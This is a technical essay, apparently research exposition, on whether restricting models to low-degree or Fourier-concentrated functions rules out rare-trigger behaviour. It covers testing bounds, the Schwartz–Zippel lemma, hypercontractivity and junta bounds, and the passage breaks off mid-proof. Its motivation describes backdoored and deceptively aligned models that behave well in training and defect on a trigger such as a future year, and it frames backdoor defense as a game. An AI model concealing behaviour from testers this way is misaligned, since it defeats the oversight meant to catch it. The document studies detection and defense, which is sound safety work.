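# Low-degree and Fourier-concentrated models as a limit on rare-trigger behavior

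## Rare triggers, and how a function on bits becomes a polynomial

A rare trigger is a small set of inputs on which a model behaves differently than it does on all others. Its density is the fraction of inputs in that set, under a stated distribution. A chatbot that answers sensibly unless the prompt contains one particular password has a rare trigger, and so does an image classifier that fails on one picture in a billion. Developers usually look for such behavior by running the model on many inputs and checking the outputs. A different approach starts from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science that writes functions on strings of bits as polynomials and uses the coefficients to determine their properties. Behavior confined to a tiny fraction of inputs needs polynomial terms that multiply many bits together, so a model built without such terms could not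 contain a rare trigger.

### What random testing misses

Suppose a trigger has density one in a million, and a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the same distribution. Each draw misses the trigger with probability 0.999999, so all 10,000 miss it with probability 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, which leaves the tester roughly a 1% chance of seeing the bad behavior at all. In general, N tests all miss a trigger of density δ with probability (1 − δ)^N, which is close to 1 as long as δ is well below 1/N. The tester would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of hitting the one-in-a-million trigger at least once. If all 10,000 tests are clean, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the density is below about 3 in 10,000.

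Users run far more inputs than testers do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur. If users' prompts followed the test distribution, one billion queries a day would hit the one-in-a-million trigger about a thousand times.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, tests cleverer ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Wu and Hilton took three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each would produce a particular unlikely next token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities, measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs per case, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.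 Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to detect tokens this rare. The best methods searched for inputs that provoke the token, then corrected their estimates for the bias the search introduced. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did less well, but still beat plain sampling.

Search can also miss inputs that produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The probability of any given hash is easy to estimate, but no practical search will find an input that produces it, because nobody can feasibly invert SHA-256. Search also fails in less exotic cases. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that input search often finds no example for the rarest tokens, so the estimated probability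 is zero.

All of this work takes the model as given. One could instead try to restrict the kind of function a model may compute, so that such triggers cannot exist. Ordinary testing would then be more informative. One rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. The rule is sound for an arbitrary function, which can take any value on the untested inputs. But if the function comes from a narrow enough class, good behavior on a sample might constrain its behavior on inputs nobody tested.

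### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

Very rare behavior can matter for mundane reasons. Inputs can shift after training and make it common, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can cause such a shift deliberately. Wu and Hilton also name a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few prompts written in 2025 would trigger the change, but most prompts written in 2032 might, so a trigger's density can depend enormously on the input distribution.

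As the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out, even billions of samples might contain no input that exposes such a model. The group's way into the problem is a comparison with backdoors. A backdoor is a modification to a model that changes its behavior on inputs carrying a secret trigger and leaves it nearly untouched elsewhere. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the comparison into a game over a class F of yes/no functions:

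1. The attacker picks an input distribution and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, picks a function f* from F that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

In the comparison, the distribution is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

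Who wins depends on F. If the defender has unlimited computing time, it wins almost certainly exactly when ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers. Small decision trees on uniformly random inputs allow a much faster defense. If two trees disagree on very few inputs, at least one of them must use a long branch on those inputs. A small tree rarely sends a random input down a long branch, so the defender checks how deep the input lands. For general circuits, cryptography can hide the backdoor from any efficient defender. A restriction that ruled out rare triggers would go further than any of these defenses, because no two different functions in the class could agree almost everywhere, and the attacker would have no legal move at step 3.

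The comparison has a flaw, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Their game requires the attacker to work with a randomly chosen trigger. Without that rule, the attacker could pick any two functions that differ on a handful of inputs, and nothing would mark either one as the original. In deceptive alignment, nothing guarantees a random trigger, and there is no attacker, so any bad behavior has to come from the architecture and the training data. This undermines the defense that works best in theory, which relearns the function several times from small samples of the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. Most of those samples miss a random trigger, but a similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so relearning may reproduce the problem.

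Restricting the function class looks better on this point, since the restriction would apply wherever the trigger lay and however it got there. The game does not cover how likely training is to produce a deceptive model.

### Functions on bits as polynomials

To make the question exact, we need a mathematical description of behavior. A computer stores every prompt as a string of bits, and we can ask a yes/no question about the model's output. Wu and Hilton turn even a vague event such as "the model writes buggy code" into a yes/no property by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and recording whether the reply ends in yes. A model and a yes/no question together define a function f from n bits to a number, which may be 0 or 1, −1 or +1, or any real-valued score.

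Mathematicians in this field usually write the input bits as −1 and +1, so that the product of any set of bits is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. This product is called the parity of the set. There are 2^n subsets of n bits, so there are 2^n parities, including the parity of the empty set, which is the constant 1.

Every function on n bits is a weighted sum of these parities, in exactly one way. In the notation of O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook,

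f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x^S

where S runs over all subsets of the n positions, x^S is the parity of the bits in S, and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. The whole sum is the Fourier expansion of f. It is a polynomial in which no bit appears squared, since the square of ±1 is 1.

We can construct the expansion for any f. For a fixed input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all n bits equals 1 when x = a. Any other x differs from a in at least one bit, which makes a factor, and therefore the product, zero. If we multiply this product by f(a), sum over all 2^n choices of a, and expand the brackets, we get f as a polynomial.

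From here on, averages are over the uniform distribution, where all 2^n inputs are equally likely, as if each bit came from its own fair coin flip. Real prompts are very different from this, which causes problems later, but the assumption makes the math much simpler. The parity of any nonempty set averages to zero, because the bits are independent and each averages to zero. Multiplying two different parities cancels the shared bits and leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the sets, so the product also averages to zero.

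Now multiply the expansion of f by x^S and take the average. Every term disappears except one:

f̂(S) = E[f(x) x^S]

where E stands for the average over inputs. A Fourier coefficient is therefore a correlation between f and one parity. If f takes values ±1, it is the fraction of inputs where f and the parity agree, minus the fraction where they disagree. The coefficient of the empty set is simply the mean of f.

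Squaring the expansion before averaging kills the cross terms in the same way, and what remains is Parseval's identity:

E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)²

The Fourier weight on a set of terms is the sum of their squared coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the total weight equals the mean square of f. This total is 1 for a function with values ±1, and it is the trigger's density for a function that equals 1 on a trigger and 0 elsewhere. The identity also applies to the difference between two functions, so the mean squared gap between f and f* is the sum of the squared gaps between their coefficients. Christiano and colleagues propose this mean squared gap as the natural measure of closeness when the functions in their game take real values.

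The degree of f is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient. Equivalently, as O'Donnell sets as an exercise, f has degree at most d exactly when it is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d bits. A low-degree model can therefore depend on the entire input, but only by adding up functions that each depend on a few bits.

### AND and parity on two bits

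The two-bit case is small enough to work out by hand. Let g equal 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND with +1 standing for "true". We can think of g as marking a trigger of density 1/4.

| x₁ | x₂ | Parity x₁x₂ | AND, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The quickest route to the expansion is the product form that Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, uses for ANDs of any length. Each factor is 1 when its bit is +1 and 0 when it is −1:

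g = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

At (+1, +1) the four terms add up to 1. At (+1, −1) they give 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and the other two rows also come to 0. The correlation formula gives the same coefficients. Since g is zero outside the top row, only that row contributes to the averages, and every parity there equals +1, so each coefficient is 1/4. The squared coefficients are 1/16 each and add up to 1/4, the density.

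For a version of AND that answers −1 or +1, take 2g − 1:

2g − 1 = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

(O'Donnell uses −1 for "true", which changes the signs of some coefficients but not their sizes.) Each term now has Fourier weight ¼, so a quarter of the weight is at degree 0, half at degree 1 and a quarter at degree 2.

Two-bit parity, x₁x₂, is already its own expansion, with a single coefficient of 1 and all of its weight at degree 2. AND also has degree 2, but losing the top term affects it less. Removing ½x₁x₂ from AND leaves a linear function that is off by exactly ½ on every input, while removing x₁x₂ from parity leaves the constant 0, which carries no information about the answer. No linear function approximates parity better than 0 does in mean square, since parity has zero correlation with the constant and with each single bit.

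### How much one bit matters

The influence of a bit on a ±1-valued function is the probability, at a random input, that flipping the bit changes the output. For two-bit AND, flipping x₁ changes the output only when x₂ is +1, so each bit has influence ½. For parity, every flip changes the output, so each bit has influence 1. In the expansion, flipping a bit reverses the sign of the terms that contain it and leaves the others unchanged. The bit's influence equals the Fourier weight on the terms that contain it, which is ¼ + ¼ = ½ for AND and 1 for parity.

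Total influence is the sum of the influences of all the bits, which here is 1 for AND and 2 for parity. A term with k bits is counted k times in that sum, so total influence is also the average number of bits per term, with the Fourier weights as probabilities. Low total influence does not guarantee that a function is free of hidden behavior.

A cap on total influence does not rule out rare triggers. AND on 20 bits gives its unusual answer on one input out of 1,048,576, almost exactly the density in the testing example. Flipping a bit changes the output only when the other 19 bits are all +1, so each bit has influence 1/2^19 and the total is about 0.00004. Parity on 20 bits has total influence 20, the highest possible, but each of its two answers occurs on half the inputs, so any tester would notice both immediately. The cap would therefore exclude parity and allow the one-in-a-million trigger.

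Degree, by contrast, counts a term however little weight it carries. In the backdoor game, if f and f* both have degree at most d, then so does their difference, because subtracting polynomials never creates longer products. So asking whether a low-degree model can hold a rare trigger amounts to asking whether a low-degree polynomial can be zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs without being zero everywhere.

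## Why behavior on a tiny set of inputs needs high-degree terms

A polynomial that is nonzero on only a tiny fraction of inputs must have high degree. If a polynomial on n bits has degree at most d and is not zero everywhere, it is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^−d of all inputs. For example, a degree-3 polynomial that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least one input in eight, however large n is.

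### The proof

The proof is by induction on the number of bits. With no bits at all, p is a constant, and a nonzero constant is nonzero on its only input. Now assume the lemma for n − 1 bits, and separate the terms of p that contain the last bit from those that don't:

p(x) = q(x′) + xₙ r(x′)

Here x′ is the first n − 1 bits. The polynomial q has degree at most d, and r has degree at most d − 1 because xₙ has been factored out of each of its terms.

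If r is zero everywhere, p equals q and doesn't depend on the last bit, so the lemma for n − 1 bits finishes the proof. Otherwise r is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^−(d−1) of the settings of x′. For each of those settings, p equals q + r when xₙ = +1 and q − r when xₙ = −1. These values differ by 2r, which is not zero, so they cannot both be zero. Therefore p is nonzero on at least half of the inputs that extend these settings, which is at least a fraction 2^−d of all inputs.

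A different argument shows that every input is within d bit flips of one where p is nonzero. Let S be the set of bits in a largest term of p. Fixing the bits outside S at their values in any given input leaves a polynomial in the bits of S. By O'Donnell's formula for fixing bits, only terms of p that contain all of S can affect its coefficient on x^S, and no other term contains all of S because S is as large as possible. The coefficient is therefore unchanged and nonzero, so some setting of the bits in S, which number at most d, makes p nonzero. If p is the difference between a low-degree model and a low-degree intended function, and the two differ anywhere, then every prompt is within d bit flips of one where they differ.

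The bound is exact because the AND of d bits, written as the product of the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2, has degree d and is nonzero on exactly a fraction 2^−d of inputs. The lemma also implies that a function that is nonzero only on a set of density δ must have degree at least log₂(1/δ). The degree must be at least 20 for a density of one in a million, and at least 30 for one in a billion.

### Where the lemma comes from

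Computer scientists usually call results of this type the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2025) uses the fuller name Ore–DeMillo–Lipton–Schwartz–Zippel and proves a version for inputs with a fixed number of ones. According to *On Zeros of a Polynomial in a Finite Grid* (Bishnoi, Clark and colleagues, 2015), Øystein Ore proved the first case in 1922, for variables that range over a whole finite field. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, Richard Zippel, and Jack Schwartz published related results between 1978 and 1980.

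The best-known form of the lemma bounds the fraction of zeros by d/s, where d is the polynomial's degree and s is the number of values each variable can take. For bits, s = 2, so this bound is useless once d reaches 2. The 2^−d version follows from a 1993 theorem by Noga Alon and Zoltán Füredi, who were studying how many hyperplanes it takes to cover every corner of an n-dimensional cube except one. The answer is n. Each hyperplane is the set of zeros of a linear polynomial, and multiplying the n polynomials together gives a polynomial of degree n that is nonzero at a single corner. Likewise, if two functions differ on exactly one n-bit prompt, their difference needs a term containing all n bits. In arithmetic modulo 2, the 2^−d bound gives the minimum distance of the Reed–Muller codes, a family of error-correcting codes from 1954.

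Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recalls that program testing was one of the original motives for the lemma and drove DeMillo and Lipton (1978), in *A Probabilistic Remark on Algebraic Program Testing*. DeMillo and Lipton were writing for software engineers, and they did not state the result as a formal lemma because they thought a formal-looking paper would put those readers off. They included half a page of figures on how efficient random testing would be. Lipton also notes that DeMillo and Lipton, Zippel, and Schwartz all used the two ideas in the proof above: split off one variable, then use the fact that a polynomial in one variable has few zeros.

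None of these papers applies the argument to verifying AI models. Doing so is an extrapolation, and it needs premises that were not a concern when testing algebraic identities.

### From the lemma to a test

The argument runs as follows:

1. Test inputs are strings of n independent fair bits.
2. The intended function f, which gives the right output on every input, has degree at most d.
3. The model f* has degree at most d.
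4. The difference f* − f then has degree at most d.
5. By the lemma, f* and f agree on every input or differ on at least a fraction 2^−d of them.
6. If they differ anywhere, N random tests all miss the difference with probability at most (1 − 2^−d)^N.

The conclusion at step 5 is familiar in coding theory. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube*, use it to treat low-degree polynomials as an error-correcting code, a set of strings in which any two differ in many places. They state it for values in any Abelian group, so it covers models that output either one number or a list of numbers.

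Suppose the tester wants a faulty model to have at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Setting (1 − 2^−d)^N equal to 0.001 gives N ≈ ln(1000) · 2^d, or about 6.9 · 2^d.

| Degree at most | Smallest possible disagreement | Random tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 input in 8 | 52 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 7,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | about 7.2 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | about 7.4 billion |
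| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 7.6 trillion |

At a billion tests a day, degree 30 would take about a week and degree 40 about 21 years, regardless of prompt length.

For an arbitrary model, 10,000 clean tests show only that the density of bad behavior is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if the model and the intended function both have degree at most 10, a model that was wrong anywhere would have at most about a 0.006% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the tester can be very confident that the model is right on every input, including untested ones. This guarantee weakens quickly as the degree rises. At degree 13, a faulty model could pass the same tests almost 30% of the time.

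The tester has to choose the inputs at random, and nobody should be able to fit the model to them beforehand. A polynomial of degree at most 3 on 1,000 bits has 166,667,501 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero on one input puts one linear condition on those coefficients, so if there are fewer inputs than coefficients, some nonzero polynomial is zero on all of them. Someone who knew the 52 test inputs in advance could add such a polynomial to the intended function. The resulting model would still have degree at most 3, pass every test, and be wrong on at least an eighth of all inputs.

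### The intended function must be low-degree too

Restricting the model to low degree does not rule out rare failures, because the intended function may itself have high degree. Suppose a model should raise an alarm only when 20 particular bits are all +1. The intended function is then a 20-bit AND. A model that never raises the alarm is a constant, with degree 0, yet it is wrong on one input in 1,048,576, and random testing would almost certainly miss the fault. The guarantee therefore covers hidden departures from simple behavior, but not a simple model's failure to handle a rare exception.

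This may be the hardest premise to defend for a real system, because people want AI models to make some rare exceptions, such as refusing a request only when a particular combination of details makes it dangerous.

### Recognizing a bad output

The tester also has to recognize a wrong output. Software engineers call whatever makes this judgment an oracle. Francel and Rugaber's *Symptom Based Error Detection* gives a human tester and an automated regression testing system as examples. An oracle that overlooks half of all wrong outputs at random roughly doubles the number of tests required. But if the oracle has a systematic blind spot and approves every wrong output the model produces, no amount of testing will help.

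For many tasks, the tester can't specify the one right output and instead uses a check, such as "does this code contain a bug?" The tester must then apply the lemma to the model and the check combined, and the check can raise the degree. Suppose the model's output is a single number given by a degree-5 polynomial in the input bits, and the check is a degree-4 polynomial in that number. The combination can have degree 20, which lowers the smallest possible density of bad behavior from one in 32 to about one in a million.

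Checks on longer outputs can raise the degree even more. Suppose a model copies 20 input bits to its output, so that every output bit has degree 1. If the check tests whether the output equals one forbidden string, the model and check together compute a 20-bit AND, which has degree 20, and the model produces the forbidden string on one input in 1,048,576. Wu and Hilton use GPT-4 to check whether a piece of code contains bugs, so the combined function includes GPT-4 and its degree could be very high.

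Comparing the whole output with a known correct output avoids the problem. If each output coordinate of the model and of the intended function has degree at most d, any coordinate that differs somewhere differs on at least a fraction 2^−d of inputs, however many coordinates there are. In the copying example, this bound is weak because the intended function, "copy everything except the forbidden string", has high degree.

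### The spectrum of a k-bit AND

The lemma proves that a rare trigger has some high-degree term. The term could still be negligible, with nearly all of the Fourier weight at low degree. For an AND, it is easy to see how the weight is actually distributed. Multiplying out the product form gives

AND(x₁, …, x_k) = ∏ (1 + xᵢ)/2 = 2^−k Σ x^S

where S runs over all subsets of the k bits. There are 2^k coefficients, all equal to 2^−k. If the trigger is some other pattern of +1s and −1s, some of the signs change and the sizes stay the same. Each squared coefficient is 4^−k, and together they add up to 2^−k, the density of the trigger.

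Since all the coefficients are the same size, the share of the weight at each degree depends only on how many subsets have that many bits. The share at degree j is C(k, j)/2^k, the probability of getting j heads in k fair coin flips. The weight is therefore centered on degree k/2, with a standard deviation of √k/2.

For k = 20, the weight is centered at degree 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and about 96% of it lies between degrees 6 and 14. Only 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 of the 1,048,576 terms have degree 3 or less, so they carry about 0.13% of the weight.

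Dropping the terms of degree above 3 removes almost all of the function's value on the trigger input. By Parseval's identity, the remaining terms give the best mean-square approximation of degree at most 3. On the trigger input, where the AND equals 1, every parity is +1 and this approximation is only 1,351/1,048,576, or about 0.0013.

### Every small set has little low-degree weight

An AND is only one kind of trigger. A trigger could be any collection of inputs, with no simple rule describing it. The level-d inequality covers all of them. Let g equal 1 on a set of density α and 0 elsewhere. O'Donnell proves that, for every whole number d between 1 and 2 ln(1/α),

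weight of g at degree d or less ≤ ( (2e/d) · ln(1/α) )^d · α²

The total weight of g is α, so dividing by α gives a limit on the share of the weight at low degree. For fixed d, this limit shrinks almost in proportion to α because the logarithm grows slowly.

Filmus proves a simpler version, in which the weight at degree d or less is at most 3^d · α^(3/2). It also holds for functions with values −1, 0 and 1, so it applies directly to half the difference between two ±1-valued functions that disagree on a fraction α of inputs. At a density of 2^−20, the limits compare with the 20-bit AND as follows:

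| Degree at most | Limit from O'Donnell's version | Limit from Filmus's version | Actual share for the 20-bit AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 12% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 24% | 2.1% |

Any one-in-a-million trigger therefore has at least 98.5% of its weight above degree 3. The limits weaken quickly as the degree rises, and by degree 7 neither formula rules anything out at this density, although the lemma still requires the trigger to have degree at least 20.

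### How hypercontractivity gives the inequality

The inequality rests on the fact that low-degree polynomials cannot be very spiky. One way to measure spikiness is to compare the average fourth power of a function with the square of its average square. For the trigger function g, both the average square and the average fourth power equal α, so the ratio is α/α² = 1/α, which is huge for a rare trigger. For a polynomial h of degree at most d, the ratio is limited:

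E[h⁴] ≤ 9^d · (E[h²])²

This alone shows that if a function equal to 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere has degree at most d, the set has density at least 9^−d. The lemma gives the stronger bound of 2^−d, but spikiness also gives information about functions that have only some of their weight at low degree.

To see this, let h be the low-degree part of g, meaning the sum of its terms of degree d or less. The weight of h is E[h²], which equals E[gh], because the terms of g above degree d average to zero against h. Now g is zero outside the trigger, so h must get all of this weight from its values on a tiny set. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

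E[gh] ≤ (E[h⁴])^(1/4) · α^(3/4)

By the limit on spikiness, the first factor is at most 3^(d/2) · (E[h²])^(1/2). If we write W for E[h²], then W ≤ 3^(d/2) · W^(1/2) · α^(3/4). Dividing by W^(1/2) and squaring gives W ≤ 3^d · α^(3/2), which is Filmus's version of the inequality.

Hypercontractivity explains why low-degree polynomials are not spiky. A noisy version of an input keeps each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with a fresh coin flip. The noise operator T_ρ replaces a function's value at each input with its average over the noisy versions of that input. A parity of j bits keeps its value if all j bits survive and averages to zero if any bit is replaced, so T_ρ multiplies every term of degree j by ρ^j, which shrinks high-degree terms the most.

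Averaging flattens peaks, and hypercontractivity measures by how much. One case, known as Bonami's lemma, is that with ρ = 1/√3,

E[(T_ρ f)⁴] ≤ (E[f²])²

for every function f on bits, however spiky. Its proof uses the same split as the 2^−d lemma. Write f = u + xₙv, where u and v do not depend on the last bit. After noise this becomes T_ρu + xₙT_ρv/√3. When we expand the fourth power and average over xₙ, the odd powers of xₙ vanish, leaving

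E[(T_ρu)⁴] + 2E[(T_ρu)²(T_ρv)²] + (1/9)E[(T_ρv)⁴]

Let a = E[u²] and b = E[v²]. By the induction assumption and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most a² + 2ab + b²/9, which is at most (a + b)² = E[f²]².

For a polynomial h of degree at most d, multiplying each term of degree j by 3^(j/2) raises the weight, E[h²], by a factor of at most 3^d. Applying the noise operator to the result gives back h, so by Bonami's lemma E[h⁴] is at most (3^d · E[h²])², which is the limit on spikiness we needed.

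The same limit helps with models that output real numbers. The 2^−d lemma guarantees only that a difference is nonzero, and a tester might not notice an error of a billionth. Combining the limit with the Paley–Zygmund inequality, a standard result that bounds how often a variable can be close to zero, shows that a difference of degree at most d exceeds half its root-mean-square size on at least (9/16) · 9^−d of inputs. At degree 3, that is about one input in 1,300. ±1-valued functions don't have this problem because any disagreement between them has size 2.

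O'Donnell's version of the level-d inequality comes from adjusting the amount of noise to the density of the set. Intuitively, noise usually moves an input out of a small set. If we apply noise with correlation ρ to a random input from a set of density α, the result is still in the set with probability at most α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). With α = 2^−20 and ρ = 1/2, this is just under 1%. For the 20-bit AND, each of the 20 bits is still +1 with probability 3/4, so the input still satisfies the AND with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Low-degree terms keep much of their size under noise, so a function that noise shrinks this much cannot have much low-degree weight.

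### High degree does not imply a rare trigger

A rare trigger needs high-degree terms, but a function can have high-degree terms without any rare behavior. Parity on 20 bits has all its weight at degree 20, even higher than the AND's weight, yet neither of its two outputs is rare. High-degree terms in a model are therefore not evidence of a hidden trigger, and a limit on degree also excludes many functions that ordinary testing could have checked.

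## Four restrictions that are easily confused: low degree, few inputs, few terms, concentrated weight

A cap on degree is only one way to require a simple Fourier expansion, and the alternatives have confusingly similar names. For a function f on n bits with values ±1, the main ones are:

- f has degree at most d, so no term multiplies more than d bits.
- f is a k-junta, meaning that its output depends on at most k of the n bits.
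- f is Fourier-sparse, meaning that it has at most s nonzero coefficients, of whatever degree.
- f is Fourier-concentrated up to degree d, meaning that all but a small amount ε of its Fourier weight lies on terms of degree d or less.

Low degree, few inputs and few terms each set a lower bound on how often a deviation occurs. The best-known theorems about circuits establish concentrated weight, which sets no such bound.

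One experiment in *Learning Boolean functions with concentrated spectra* (Mixon and Peterson, 2015) involves all four restrictions. It trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after shrinking each image to 25 black-or-white pixels. Despite its title, the paper defines its class as the signs of polynomials with at most k terms, which is closer to sparsity than to concentration. The training method also discards every term above degree 3, and every function on 25 bits is a 25-junta anyway. The final classifier used 150 terms and misclassified 28 of 3,800 test images. Taking the sign of a polynomial can create new terms, so the caps on terms and degree don't carry over to the classifier's answers. Only the limit of 25 bits guarantees anything about rare behavior, and it still allows behavior that occurs on just one input in 33,554,432.

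### Low degree with yes/no outputs

The 2^−d lemma holds for any polynomial, whatever values it takes. If the outputs are only ±1, a degree cap of d also forces every coefficient to be a whole-number multiple of 2^(1−d).

If a ±1-valued function of ±1 bits has degree at most d, its Fourier coefficients are all whole-number multiples of 2^(1−d). O'Donnell sets the proof as an exercise. With the bits and outputs written as 0 and 1, the function is a sum of products of factors yᵢ and 1 − yᵢ, with one product for each input where it equals 1. Multiplying these out gives whole-number coefficients. Replacing each yᵢ with (1 − xᵢ)/2 restores the ±1 bits, and a term with at most d bits then has a denominator of at most 2^d. Changing the outputs back to ±1 doubles every coefficient, apart from a shift in the constant, so the coefficients are multiples of 2^(1−d).

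For example, the function that equals −1 when three bits are all the same and +1 otherwise is

½ − ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃

It depends on three bits but has degree 2, and its coefficients are all ±½, the smallest size that degree 2 allows.

The squared coefficients add up to 1, and each nonzero one is at least 4^(1−d), so f has at most 4^(d−1) terms. At degree 3, f has at most 16 of the 166,667,501 terms available on 1,000 bits. The mean of f is one of the coefficients, so the density of each answer is a multiple of 2^−d. In the three-bit example, "all the same" has density 1/4.

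A degree cap also limits how many bits a yes/no function can use. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1994 that a ±1-valued function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) bits:

1. Take any bit xᵢ that affects f. Let g be half the difference between f with xᵢ set to +1 and f with xᵢ set to −1. Terms without xᵢ cancel, and the other terms lose one bit, so g has degree at most d − 1.
2. The function g is nonzero exactly where flipping xᵢ changes the output. By the lemma, that happens on at least a fraction 2^−(d−1) of inputs, so xᵢ has influence at least 2^(1−d).
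3. Total influence is the average number of bits per term, weighted by Fourier weight, so it is at most d.
4. At most d/2^(1−d) = d·2^(d−1) bits can therefore have any influence.

A yes/no function of degree 10 depends on at most 5,120 bits, however long the prompt is, and flipping any one of those bits changes the output on at least 1 in 512 inputs.

*An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables...* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018) removes the factor of d, lowering the bound to 6.614·2^d. The proof replaces each bit's influence with a weight of 2^−j, where j is the degree of the largest term containing that bit. Some set of at most d³ bits contains at least one bit from every term of degree d, so fixing those bits lowers the degree by at least one. The bits in the set contribute at most d³/2^d to the total weight, and the remaining bits contribute at most the maximum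 total weight for a function of degree d − 1. Repeating this down to degree 0 bounds the total by the sum of d³/2^d over all d, which is 26. Using Nisan and Szegedy's bound for the small degrees reduces 26 to 6.614.

*A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables in a bounded degree Boolean function* (Wellens, 2019) reduced the constant to 4.416, and *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions* (Wellens, 2020) reduced it to 4.394. The 2020 bound is tighter than Nisan and Szegedy's from degree 9 upward. It allows a degree-10 function to depend on at most 4,499 bits.

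No bound can do much better than 2^d. A decision tree can read just d bits of any one input, choosing each bit according to the values of the earlier ones, and still depend on 2^d − 1 bits overall. Chiarelli and colleagues improve on the tree with functions that depend on 3·2^(d−1) − 2 bits. Their degree-2 example is

½(s + t)x + ½(s − t)y

which equals sx when s and t agree and sy when they don't. It uses four bits, exactly Nisan and Szegedy's limit for degree 2.

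Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables...*, proves a version for inputs that aren't bits. If each input symbol has q ≥ 3 possible values, a yes/no function of degree d depends on at most m·q^d symbols, where m = 2q(q² + 4q + 1)/(q − 1)⁴. Degree here is the largest number of symbols in any term. A byte has 256 possible values, so a yes/no function whose terms each involve at most two bytes depends on at most 528 bytes of its input.

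These limits hold only for functions with yes/no outputs. For example, the average of n bits has degree 1 but depends on all n. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) shows only that a degree-d function with values anywhere between −1 and 1 is within ε, in root mean square, of a junta whose number of inputs depends on d and ε but not on n.

### Few inputs

A k-junta's k bits divide the inputs into 2^k equal groups, and its output is the same for every input in a group. Each output it produces therefore occurs on at least a fraction 2^−k of inputs. Two k-juntas may depend on different bits, up to 2k in total, so this argument only shows that two different k-juntas disagree on at least a fraction 4^−k of inputs. But a k-junta has degree at most k, so the lemma raises this bound to 2^−k.

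A yes/no function of degree 10 is a 4,499-junta, meaning it depends on at most 4,499 input variables, but this count gives only a weak bound on how rare its behavior can be. A general 4,499-junta can have a behavior that occurs on just one in 2^4,499 inputs, while any behavior of a degree-10 function must occur on at least one in 1,024.

A tester who knows which k bits a small junta depends on doesn't need random testing. Running the model once for each setting of those bits, with the other bits set to anything, gives its complete truth table. For k = 20 this takes 1,048,576 runs and leaves no chance of a miss, while random testing at degree 20 takes about 7.2 million runs for 99.9% confidence. For k = 40, at a billion runs a day, the complete table takes about three years and random testing about 21.

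With the truth table, a tester also doesn't have to assume that the intended function is simple, because the table shows what the model does on every input. The faulty alarm that never goes off has a truth table with a single row, and anyone who knows that the alarm should sometimes go off will spot the fault. But the tester still has to know what the exceptions are.

### Few terms

Suppose f and f* take values ±1 and disagree on a fraction α of inputs, where they differ by 2. Each Fourier coefficient is the average of the function times a parity, so each coefficient differs by at most 2α between f and f*. By Parseval's identity, the squared differences between coefficients add up to 4α. Each coefficient contributes at most 4α², so at least 1/α coefficients must differ. For example, a trigger that flips the output on one input in a million changes at least a million coefficients, each by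 at most two millionths.

This is a case of the uncertainty principle, which O'Donnell traces to a 1973 paper by Matolcsi and Szücs. For any function g on bits that is not zero everywhere, with any real values,

(density of the set where g ≠ 0) × (number of nonzero coefficients of g) ≥ 1

The general proof uses the same two facts. Let δ be the density and s the number of nonzero coefficients.

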